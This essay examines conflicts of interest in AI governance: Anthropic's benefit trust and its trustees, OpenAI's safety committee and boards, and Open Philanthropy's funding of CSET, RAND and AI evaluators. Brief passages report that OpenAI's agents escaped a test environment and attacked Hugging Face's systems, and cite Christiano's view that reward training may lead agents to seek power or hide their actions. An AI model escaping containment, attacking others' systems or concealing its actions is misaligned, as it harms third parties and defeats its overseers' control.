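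The public has little legal power over the trustees. Most trusts exist for particular beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim. Its aim is the same as the company's, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust's lawyers wrote that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They did not mention anyone outside the company and its investors.

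A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic defended this override as a precaution, since the trust was an experiment and few such designs work at the first attempt. But the company did not publish the thresholds or the trust agreement. An early essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had therefore never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops pointed out that a separate, unpublished voting agreement might also bind the trust's choice of directors.

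### Founders' votes in the October 2026 filing

Some of this secrecy ended on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed the registration statement that US companies need to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 33 documents attached to the filing include the trust and founder agreements. The essay's complaint that outsiders could not read the trust's terms was fair for three years but is now much weaker.

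Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a new source of power alongside the trust, a single Class F share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder business, including the election of every director the trust does not choose, so the founders can outvote all other voters combined. Together, the founders and the trust can fill the whole board.

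Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they could give away 98% and still keep the controlling vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its vote follows the split among ordinary voters. The share lapses after their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could have the most influence on the board after the founders' share lapses.

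Until then, the founders may be able to overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that they can do so together with the employees. Employees vote on a few matters through a special class of stock, which they lose if they leave for a competitor. On Mowshowitz's reading, the people best placed to overrule the trustees are the executives whom the trustees are supposed to check, with the support of their own staff. That may reassure someone who mainly fears pressure from investors, but it is a serious weakness for anyone who wanted a check on the founders.

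The trust was meant to make the board more independent of management. But because it elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and is exempt from the usual requirement to have an independent committee for nominations and governance. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

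The trust has also been slow to use its power. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026 and appears to have taken the last of the trust's four seats. Jay Kreps, whom the trustees had chosen earlier, resigned in May, and they had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the charter let Dario Amodei break a tie. For more than four months, the trust's directors were not a majority of the board, although the trust had the right to elect one.

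### The trustees and why they left

Nine people had served as Anthropic trustees by late October 2026. The company's announcements list their outside posts and give at least a formal reason for each departure.

| Trustee | Main outside post while a trustee | Served | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND | 2023 to December 2023 | To pre-empt conflicts with RAND's policy work |
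| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 | To join the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head, Effective Ventures US; later chief executive, Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 | Still serving |
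| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, until July 2026 | January to August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | Since July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor, Harvard University | Since October 2026 | Still serving |

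Matheny's departure was the only one that Anthropic attributed to avoiding a conflict of interest. RAND was advising the federal government on AI at the time, and it was awkward for a trustee of one AI company to lead that work. Christiano's departure prevented a more serious conflict, since his new government job involved testing the most capable AI models, but Anthropic described it only as a move to another post. Bahl and Robinson "concluded their terms" (Anthropic, 2026), and both praised the company's leaders when they left. Because terms last one year, that phrase could mean that they chose to stop, that their colleagues wanted new people, or that everyone agreed they should leave.

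The reason given for Matheny's exit is hard to reconcile with later appointments. If RAND's policy work was reason enough for its chief executive to leave the trust, the same argument would seem to apply to Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Anthropic recruited him because AI increasingly affects national security. Carnegie and Brookings also publish on technology policy. RAND, however, operates research centres for the federal government, so its advice reaches officials more directly, and Bernanke is a fellow at Brookings who does not manage other people's research. Anthropic has not published a rule on which outside posts are acceptable.

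In the National Academies committee's terms, Fontaine has a conflict of obligation. He owes the trust his judgement about Anthropic's mission, and he owes his think tank's readers a candid view of AI companies. The records contain no evidence that he has failed at either. Readers of the think tank's work on AI would still want to know about his role at the trust, much as readers of *Decoding Intentions* needed to know about Toner's seat on OpenAI's board.

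Another possible conflict arose in October 2026, when Anthropic put about 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Kahn described the fund as separate from the trust and intended partly for donations to philanthropic organisations. The shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. Shah and Fontaine both run nonprofits that depend on donations, so they would have an obvious secondary interest if their own organisations applied for money. A rule barring grants to trustees' employers would solve most of the problem.

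The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. The first five included Christiano, a technical AI safety researcher, and Robinson and Shah, who both had close ties to effective altruism through their work. Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell. The four who joined later came from foreign policy, law, economics and physics. Mowshowitz complained that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic still listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise in its filing, but no trustee in late October had made a career in it. Stubbs has written about whether other scientists can reproduce research done with AI, a related but much narrower subject.

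This shift weakens the theory that a single movement controls Anthropic through its trust, but it may also have weakened the trust itself. Experts in central banking or diplomacy can judge whether a company is behaving responsibly in general, but they must rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a particular model is dangerous. Some are also close to the company's work. Anthropic said that Bernanke, who helps oversee the company, would also contribute to its economic research.

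Departures have left at least one of the trust's five seats empty for most of its existence, including the whole period since Matheny left in December 2023. The trust had three members for more than a year after Christiano left, and it fell back to three in January and again in August 2026.

### Cuéllar's three roles

In little more than a year, Cuéllar went from studying AI policy for California to overseeing Anthropic and then working for it. While president of the Carnegie Endowment, he led the state's Working Group on AI Frontier Models with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The group's 2025 study informed California's AI safety law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed.

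Cuéllar held no known post at Anthropic while he worked on the study. Its conclusions could have been a return for his later appointment only if he expected it, and there is no evidence that he did. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic and the existing trustees chose him because they had seen from the study that he knew the subject and took an approach they could support. That does not make the study biased, but it does mean that a public role advising on how to regulate AI companies helped qualify him for a role at one of them.

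When he became a trustee on January 21, 2026, Cuéllar was still Carnegie's president and chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large American grantmaker. Anthropic disclosed both posts and said he would leave Carnegie in July for Stanford, where he was to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. For six months he owed duties to both the think tank and Anthropic's trust. He was still largely independent of the company, because he owned no shares in it and his career did not depend on it. But he had become less independent as a commentator on AI companies, which gave readers of Carnegie's work on AI a new reason for caution.

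On August 4 Anthropic named Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, and he left the trust to take the job, which ended his independence from the company. Dastin reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that Cuéllar would answer to Daniela Amodei and manage relations with the US government and other countries. Until then he had helped choose directors who supervise her. Narasimhan joined the board and Bernanke joined the trust during Cuéllar's seven months as a trustee, so he presumably had a say in appointing two people who now help oversee the management he belongs to.

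Anthropic had good reasons to want Cuéllar. The Trump administration had blacklisted the company's technology at the Pentagon after a dispute over military uses, and had temporarily barred it from selling its best models to foreigners. A company spokesperson described Cuéllar as a consensus builder with wide experience of government and expertise in AI. Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, expected him to be "open-minded" about the administration's positions. Cass's support carries some weight because it crosses party lines, although he also called Cuéllar a friend. He praised Cuéllar's fitness for the new job but did not address whether a trustee should have taken it.

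Cuéllar's move can also be defended. He left the trust to join the company, so he never held both posts at once, and the change was public immediately. Nobody expects a company's head of global affairs to be neutral about the company. A former trustee may also bring the trust's concerns into management, which makes most of the decisions.

How he acted before he left matters more, but the announcements do not show when Anthropic first raised the job with him. If that was in late July, his work as a trustee was hardly affected. If the talks began in the spring, he was overseeing people who were considering hiring him, and he should have stepped aside from decisions about the board during the talks. Anthropic may have required this, but it has not published an account of any recusal.

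The appointment could also affect trustees who never apply for a job. Once one overseer has moved straight into a senior executive job, others can see that they could do the same and that criticizing the company might ruin their chances. Government ethics rules often require a cooling-off period, during which an official may not take certain work with a company the official used to supervise. A similar rule for trustees would have prevented Anthropic from hiring a valuable recruit in August 2026, or at least delayed him. It would also have made it easier to believe Anthropic's claim that the trustees are independent of its management.

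### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI instead placed its main safety check inside its own board. In May 2024 it formed a Safety and Security Committee of four directors, with Bret Taylor as chair and Altman among the members, and gave it 90 days to make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Weeks earlier, the company had broken up a team that worked on the safety of future AI systems. Two leaders of that work, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and Leike criticised OpenAI as he went. Fortune (2024) presented the committee as Altman's new safety team. That overstated his formal position, since Taylor was chair, but the underlying concern was fair, because a chief executive who wants to release a product should not help decide whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

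OpenAI then added outsiders. Paul Nakasone, a retired army general with a background in cybersecurity, joined the board and the committee in June 2024, as OpenAI (2024) announced. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, followed in August, while Altman was still a committee member. In September OpenAI turned the committee into an independent oversight body, removed Altman from it and made Kolter its chair, which put an academic in charge of reviewing the company's most sensitive decisions.

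Kolter's position has clear advantages, because he has a senior university post to return to and his research on how language models' safeguards fail lets him question OpenAI's staff on technical details. But he also had a role at Gray Swan, a security start-up whose natural customers include AI developers, so decisions about what testing OpenAI needs could affect Gray Swan's market. He may also have a conflict of commitment, since he accepted the work while running a university department.

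State attorneys general supervise charities, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring because a nonprofit controlled the company. One condition in California's October 2025 memorandum was that the OpenAI Foundation give the committee adequate staff and resources. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page that assesses the company's compliance, a coalition called Not For Private Gain doubted within weeks that a few part-time directors could do the committee's work.

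### Two boards with mostly the same members

The California memorandum also dealt with the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. In the autumn of 2026, nine of the foundation's eleven directors sat on both. These nine must put the charitable mission first when acting for the foundation, but they also have investors to consider as directors of the company. When the foundation evaluates the company's conduct, most of its directors are therefore judging decisions they took part in.

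One practical argument for the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing and can act quickly. The foundation would also find it harder to control a business whose board shared none of its directors. OpenAI's former directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, which shows how weak an uninformed board can be. However, *OpenAI Report Card* lists business ties that make some directors' judgement harder to trust. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is also an OpenAI partner, and D'Angelo owns part of the chip maker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. These ordinary financial conflicts involve far more money than any think-tank salary.

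California required the foundation to add, within a year, one director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but it did not require separate boards. Kolter was already such a director, and Christiano became the second on September 9, 2026. OpenAI has therefore met this condition with researchers from the academic and nonprofit world, while most directors who sit on both boards are executives and investors.

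Kolter and Christiano hold two of the eleven votes, too few to pass a decision on their own. They have more influence through the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, and as observers they can hear what the company's directors discuss. The arrangement depends on the other nine directors' willingness to back the committee in a serious dispute with management.

*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment a last-minute step that did the bare minimum and looked like public relations. OpenAI was then under heavy criticism because its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Bare minimum" is accurate for the number of directors, but "last-minute" is less accurate because the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI's motive is not clear from the date, since the legal condition,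 the bad publicity and real alarm about the incident were all reasons to appoint him.

### Christiano's appointment

Christiano was an odd choice if OpenAI wanted a flattering endorsement. From 2017 to 2021 he led the company's research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, served on Anthropic's trust and went into government. He has now helped oversee both companies.

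In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the danger from advanced AI to an acceptable level. He argued that once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, each improvement gives the company more and better researchers, who can make further improvements. He thought this could start within several months or take several years, and that its first six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. Companies also train their AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which may teach the agents to seek power or hide their actions when doing so raises their score. A rapid acceleration would leave less time to notice and correct such behaviour.

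Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, figures he described as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary. He said the decision was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

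That last request is sensible, and it applies to Christiano as well. A well-known critic gives a company credibility by joining it, whatever disclaimer he attaches, and OpenAI's chair, Taylor, praised Christiano's rigour in the company's announcement. But Christiano stated his low opinion of the industry's safety record on the day he joined, which makes it harder for OpenAI to present him as a satisfied expert. It also gives the public grounds to question him if he stays for years while OpenAI falls short of what he asked for.

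News reports disagreed about his position in government. The OpenAI Foundation wrote in its notice that he "is" a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced AI models, and its recusal note would make no sense if he had resigned. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he "served" as an adviser there, which suggested that he had left. It also reported that he was joining the boards of both the foundation and the company, but according to the notice he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

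A serving federal adviser joined the board of an organisation whose models his agency tests. His recusal also covers evaluations of competitors' models, which addresses the worry that he might favour OpenAI or be hard on Anthropic and Google. But the government loses his judgement in the field it hired him for, since he had worked on such evaluations at the centre and its predecessor.

Anyone who has tested several companies' models for the government may know confidential facts about their weaknesses, and recusal cannot remove that knowledge. He now sits on the board of a competitor. Confidentiality rules forbid him to pass such facts on, but he cannot forget them when he judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are good by the industry's standards. The published note covers only his government work, not whether he will step aside at OpenAI when the foundation discusses federal testing or its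 dealings with the centre.

### Decisions that leave no public trace

Appointments and exits are easy to date, so they can rule out some accounts of events. For example, Christiano left Anthropic's trust more than two years before he joined OpenAI, and Cuéllar finished the California study before he became a trustee. The records can also reveal patterns that do not appear in any single announcement, such as the trust's long-standing vacancies.

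Little is publicly known about the meetings themselves. Shah credited the trust with appointing Kreps and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board, and those choices are the clearest public evidence of what the trustees do. Their advice about particular models and any disagreements among them remain private. If Kolter's committee persuaded OpenAI to delay a release by a month, the public might see only a later release date, and the committee would look much the same from outside as one that approved everything.

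Even the reasons for a departure can be unclear. When Kreps left Anthropic's board, loops assumed that he had a conflict of interest, a common reason for technology executives to resign, but labelled this a guess. When OpenAI's directors fired Altman in 2023, they gave no examples of the conduct they objected to. Outsiders learned the details later from press reports, Toner's 2024 podcast interview and sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

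## Funding and shareholding records: who pays the policy institutes

Grants are easier to trace than shares in private companies. Open Philanthropy published a page for each large grant, with the sum, the date and often the reasons, and private foundations in the United States must file public tax returns. Investors in private companies rarely have to publish what they own. Both kinds of record matter in AI policy because the couple whose fortune paid for most of CSET's early work and some of RAND's also owned part of Anthropic.

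### A grant that came with a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, $10 million a year for three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the grant was not an investment and brought no shares. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would get a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the grant. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week.

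OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal because it expected a partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money. The funder was trying to influence a company, whereas people usually worry that a company's money will influence researchers.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed some close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Few funders would publish that much, but Open Philanthropy did not say that anyone had stepped aside from the decision. It had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising companies to work with "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted its advisers again about the grant. If those advisers included Amodei and Christiano, two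 OpenAI employees helped assess their own employer.

Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. The grant record doesn't show this, because Karnofsky's advice to the board is private, as is the advice of Anthropic's trustees.

In a footnote on the same page, Open Philanthropy said it was wary of supplying too much of any organisation's budget, because the organisation might become "accountable primarily to us". The funder would then have to choose between giving guidance that nobody else balanced and leaving the organisation with almost no accountability. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had other income, but said it was less comfortable about some of its other grantees in the field.

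### CSET and its main funder

Less than two years later, in January 2019, Open Philanthropy launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology with a five-year, $55 million grant, and the center depended heavily on its funding. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the grant. Open Philanthropy expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI and wanted them to have good advice. It also thought national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents and arms races.

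For that last point it cited *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig for the Center for a New American Security. Open Philanthropy disclosed in a footnote that it had paid for outreach about the report. This is a small example of how a funder can end up hearing its own views from several sources. Danzig's argument may still be right, but his report was not wholly independent support for the grant.

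Open Philanthropy's page on its CSET grant lists the risk that CSET might do harm by drawing "premature regulatory attention" to AI. This concern doesn't fit well with the description, sometimes made by critics, of Open Philanthropy's policy grants as a campaign for regulation. Open Philanthropy did, however, expect CSET to share its caution, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if the founding director, Jason Matheny, left. Because CSET had one main funder, it would have had reason to take that condition seriously.

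Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave more after he had gone, with two grants for general support in 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* lists the January grant at $8 million and still names Matheny as director. Its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists the August grant at $38.9 million over three years. Dewey Murdick was in charge by the time CSET announced the larger award, which it put at $42 million. On either figure, Open Philanthropy's three grants total more than $100 million.

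Murdick said in the announcement that this kind of money let CSET's researchers choose important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". General support gives an institute more room than a contract for a particular report. But CSET's director of operations, Tessa Baker, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the centre could expand the grant because the funder trusted it to pursue the mission in the grant agreement. CSET could therefore choose its topics, but within a purpose it had agreed with Open Philanthropy.

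The Hoya reported that the 2021 money would sustain CSET through 2025. The only donors of $1 million or more on CSET's (2026) list for that year are Google's charitable arm and Craig Falls, an individual. Open Philanthropy does not appear. The list covers gifts made in 2025, so it may leave out instalments of older grants, and the omission doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy had stopped paying. Open Philanthropy's three grants averaged about $14.5 million a year over 2019 to 2025, while the gifts on the 2025 list total at least $2.4 million. The true total could be much higher, since the top bracket has no ceiling. Helen Toner took over CSET just as its founding money was due to run out, and replacing it became partly her responsibility.

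### RAND

Open Philanthropy also funded work at RAND after Matheny became its president. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. He put the money into a training programme and a research fund, both in technology policy, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million that October, also to spend at his discretion, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

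Later gifts included $6 million that Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* describes another $2.5 million that he received in May 2025 for several programmes, including a new centre for China studies. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the grant record, lists a further $10 million over three years for Canary, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. With a separate $14 million gift from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity, these come to $48.5 million. The real total is higher because there was at least one more gift, in July 2024.

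A gift that the president can spend at his discretion leaves the funder little control over individual studies and ties the money to one person. Open Philanthropy had backed CSET largely because of Matheny, and it cited his record again when it backed RAND. In October 2023 he was also a trustee of Anthropic, so he was helping to oversee an AI company while deciding how to spend money from a funder whose main donor owned shares in that company. He stepped down as a trustee that December.

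RAND has large government contracts and many other donors, so it could survive losing these gifts, though a single centre within it might find that harder. Other rich donors with an interest in AI risk also support the technology centre. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* lists about $1 million in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another early investor in Anthropic.

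Tax filings suggest that policy institutes were important to Good Ventures. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which republishes data from a filing it labels 2024, lists 262 grants. The largest is $17.9 million to Georgetown for CSET, followed by $11.8 million to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows work in government, and $10.5 million to RAND. GrantExec's copy has some obvious errors, such as placing Georgetown University in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but the RAND figure exactly matches the October 2023 gift.

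Open Philanthropy also funded work outside these institutes. By the end of 2020 it had listed 37 grants with at least some bearing on AI governance. Four were for work at the Center for a New American Security, and others went to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Wilson Center and Stanford. An official in Washington who wanted a second opinion on an AI question could easily have ended up consulting another grantee.

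### The Moskovitz stake in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. In November 2025, Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved a $500 million stake into a "nonprofit vehicle" that would reinvest the returns.

Fortune (2025) reported that FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had invested $500 million in Anthropic. The stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers.

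After the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna no longer stand to get personally richer from those shares. It falls short of divestment, though, because the money available for their giving still rises and falls with Anthropic's price. It would also matter whether they kept other Anthropic shares, but the evidence on that is poor. Longterm Wiki estimates that Moskovitz holds between 0.8% and 2.5% of the company and describes the $500 million as only a portion of his holding. It values the whole holding at $4.8 billion to $14.9 billion, assuming that Anthropic was worth $595 billion in March 2026. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives a valuation of $380 billion for the funding round that closed in February, which would lower the range to between $3 billion and $9.5 billion.

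A rougher calculation uses only the $500 million figure and Anthropic's expected value, which rose about fourfold, from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion by the stock market listing. A stake worth $500 million in February would therefore have been worth about $2 billion by the listing if nobody had sold any of it, and somewhat less after allowing for new shares.

ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows total assets of $7.94 billion in 2024, but that total does not show whether the foundation held the stake. Fortune did not name the nonprofit that received the stake or give the date of the transfer, so the shares may never have belonged to Good Ventures.

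The stake is also relevant to *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET paper that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI in October 2023. Readers who knew that Toner sat on OpenAI's board could take that into account, but they were much less likely to know that CSET's main funder got most of its money from an investor in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the investment affected the paper, and Toner's co-authors quite possibly had never thought about it. An outsider judging the paper's independence would still have wanted to know about the investment.

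### Karnofsky's move and the staff's money

By February 2025 Anthropic had hired Karnofsky, the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei. According to Transformer, he led the writing of the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models.

That policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky himself raised the problem that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

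Forbes estimated that each of Anthropic's seven founders held about 1.8% of the company. Transformer calculated that their pledges to give away 80% were worth about $37.8 billion at February's valuation. If the company were valued at $1.5 trillion and their holdings were unchanged, the pledges would be worth about $150 billion. Other employees have also signed pledges, but such pledges are not legally binding, and donors often take years to start giving on a large scale.

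Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites a wider estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She expected the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Only some of this would go to AI policy. But Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expected to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, so even a small share would change who pays for the field.

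### Do evaluators depend on the companies they judge?

Critics say that the people checking AI companies increasingly depend on those companies' success for their funding. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* makes this argument using the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Eight months earlier, Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36.6 million.

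The Next Web warned that if AI shares crashed, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink just when the companies might be cutting corners to survive. Another concern is that donors with AI shares will favour nonprofits that make the industry look responsible. A commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her organisation money because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

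The size of the first effect depends on how concentrated the money is. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a grantee gets 60% of its income from one funder, and that this funder holds half its assets in a single AI company. If the company's shares halve and the funder cuts all its grants in proportion, the grantee loses

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15, or 15% of its income.

An institute with a budget of $10 million would have to find $1.5 million or lay people off. That would hurt, but most institutes could survive it. The loss depends heavily on the share of the funder's assets held in the company. If a $2 billion Anthropic stake were held alongside Good Ventures' $7.94 billion, Anthropic would make up about a fifth of the combined assets, and the grantee would lose 6% of its budget. If the funder held only Anthropic shares, the grantee would lose 30%.

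By the same arithmetic, share prices give a grantee little reason to soften any particular report. Even a report that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the grantee in the original example only 0.3% of its income, while losing the funder's goodwill could cost it the full 60%. So the critics' second worry, about what donors like to fund, deserves more attention than the first, and it would apply even to a funder that held no shares.

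Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the organization was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that it lacked the "personal stakes" of other players. He argued that philanthropy should pay for oversight because government moves slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. He said that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and that people trained at places like Redwood could later work for regulators. He also said that Redwood's kind of work clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

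This is a good argument for funding oversight, but a weaker one for funding it with money tied to AI companies. Berger's strongest evidence is that most of the roughly $7 billion Coefficient Giving has distributed came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and that the organisation was funding work on AI risk long before Anthropic existed. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now builds AI models too, so this money isn't entirely detached from the industry. Berger's reply will probably become less convincing if Anthropic's staff become major donors. Coefficient Giving openly seeks outside donors who can give more than $250,000 a year, and Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives.

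Coefficient Giving has conceded part of the critics' case. In October 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it wrote that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. Transformer, which reported this, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, as its article disclosed.

Redwood was investigating OpenAI, but the financial link of Redwood's funder was to Anthropic. Someone at OpenAI might fear that Redwood would be too harsh, and a critic of the whole industry might fear that it would be too gentle, but the grant record supports neither suspicion.

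### Whose money evaluators accept

Nonprofits that assess AI companies have quite different rules. Transformer asked several of them about theirs, and also described the policy of its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

| Organisation | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
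| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | No published conflict-of-interest policy on donations from the staff of leading AI companies |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Takes nothing from leading AI companies and does not currently accept donations from their employees |

METR has a strong practical reason for its rule, because companies cite its tests as outside evidence about their models. As written, the rule would still allow donations from an ordinary Anthropic engineer who never dealt with METR. METR told Transformer that it has usually been much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality and its reputation for it. A stricter written rule would let outsiders check that.

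An institute that refuses company money needs other funders. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes one alternative, a pooled fund that raised about $38 million for Canary, METR's joint project with RAND, including about $17 million for METR. A pooled fund makes METR less beholden to any one donor, although a careful reader would still want to know who contributed. RAND later took $10 million from Open Philanthropy for its side of Canary. A rule about METR's donors does not cover RAND's, so Canary still has an indirect link to Anthropic's early investors.

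Epoch AI's choice is easier to defend than it may seem, because the organization mainly tracks trends in AI and anyone can compare its public estimates with other data. A safety evaluator that works with confidential information needs the tighter rule because its work requires much more trust.

### Grants from OpenAI, Google and other companies

Companies also pay policy institutes directly. In August 2026 OpenAI announced grants for 14 projects on AI's economic and social effects. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that the projects would share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Recipients included US think tanks with different politics, such as the Progressive Policy Institute and the conservative American Enterprise Institute. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Tax Foundation, and groups in Asia, Europe and Brazil also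 received grants.

The average cash grant was about $71,000, enough to fund one researcher for part of a year. An established think tank is unlikely to change its view of AI law for that amount, and because OpenAI announced the grants, readers can take them into account. The recipients' political spread also makes it hard to argue that OpenAI was paying for support of one party's position, though it means OpenAI will have a working relationship with some well-connected experts whichever party holds power.

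The grants are more likely to affect which subjects get studied. OpenAI requested the proposals in one of its own policy documents and chose the winners. The American Enterprise Institute will work with the liberal Urban Institute on how AI disrupts employment, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design a new benefits system that follows the individual worker. Both subjects are worth studying, but they have little to do with whether a government should be able to stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

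Anthropic's spending follows a similar pattern on a larger scale. In June 2026 it pledged $200 million towards an economic framework for workers whom AI displaces, starting with research on displacement, according to Fortune (2026). One person Fortune interviewed argued that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms instead of leaving it to the companies. Transformer reported that Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation. That is twenty times the cash OpenAI gave the 14 projects, so think-tank grants may be a fairly minor part of how AI companies try to shape policy.

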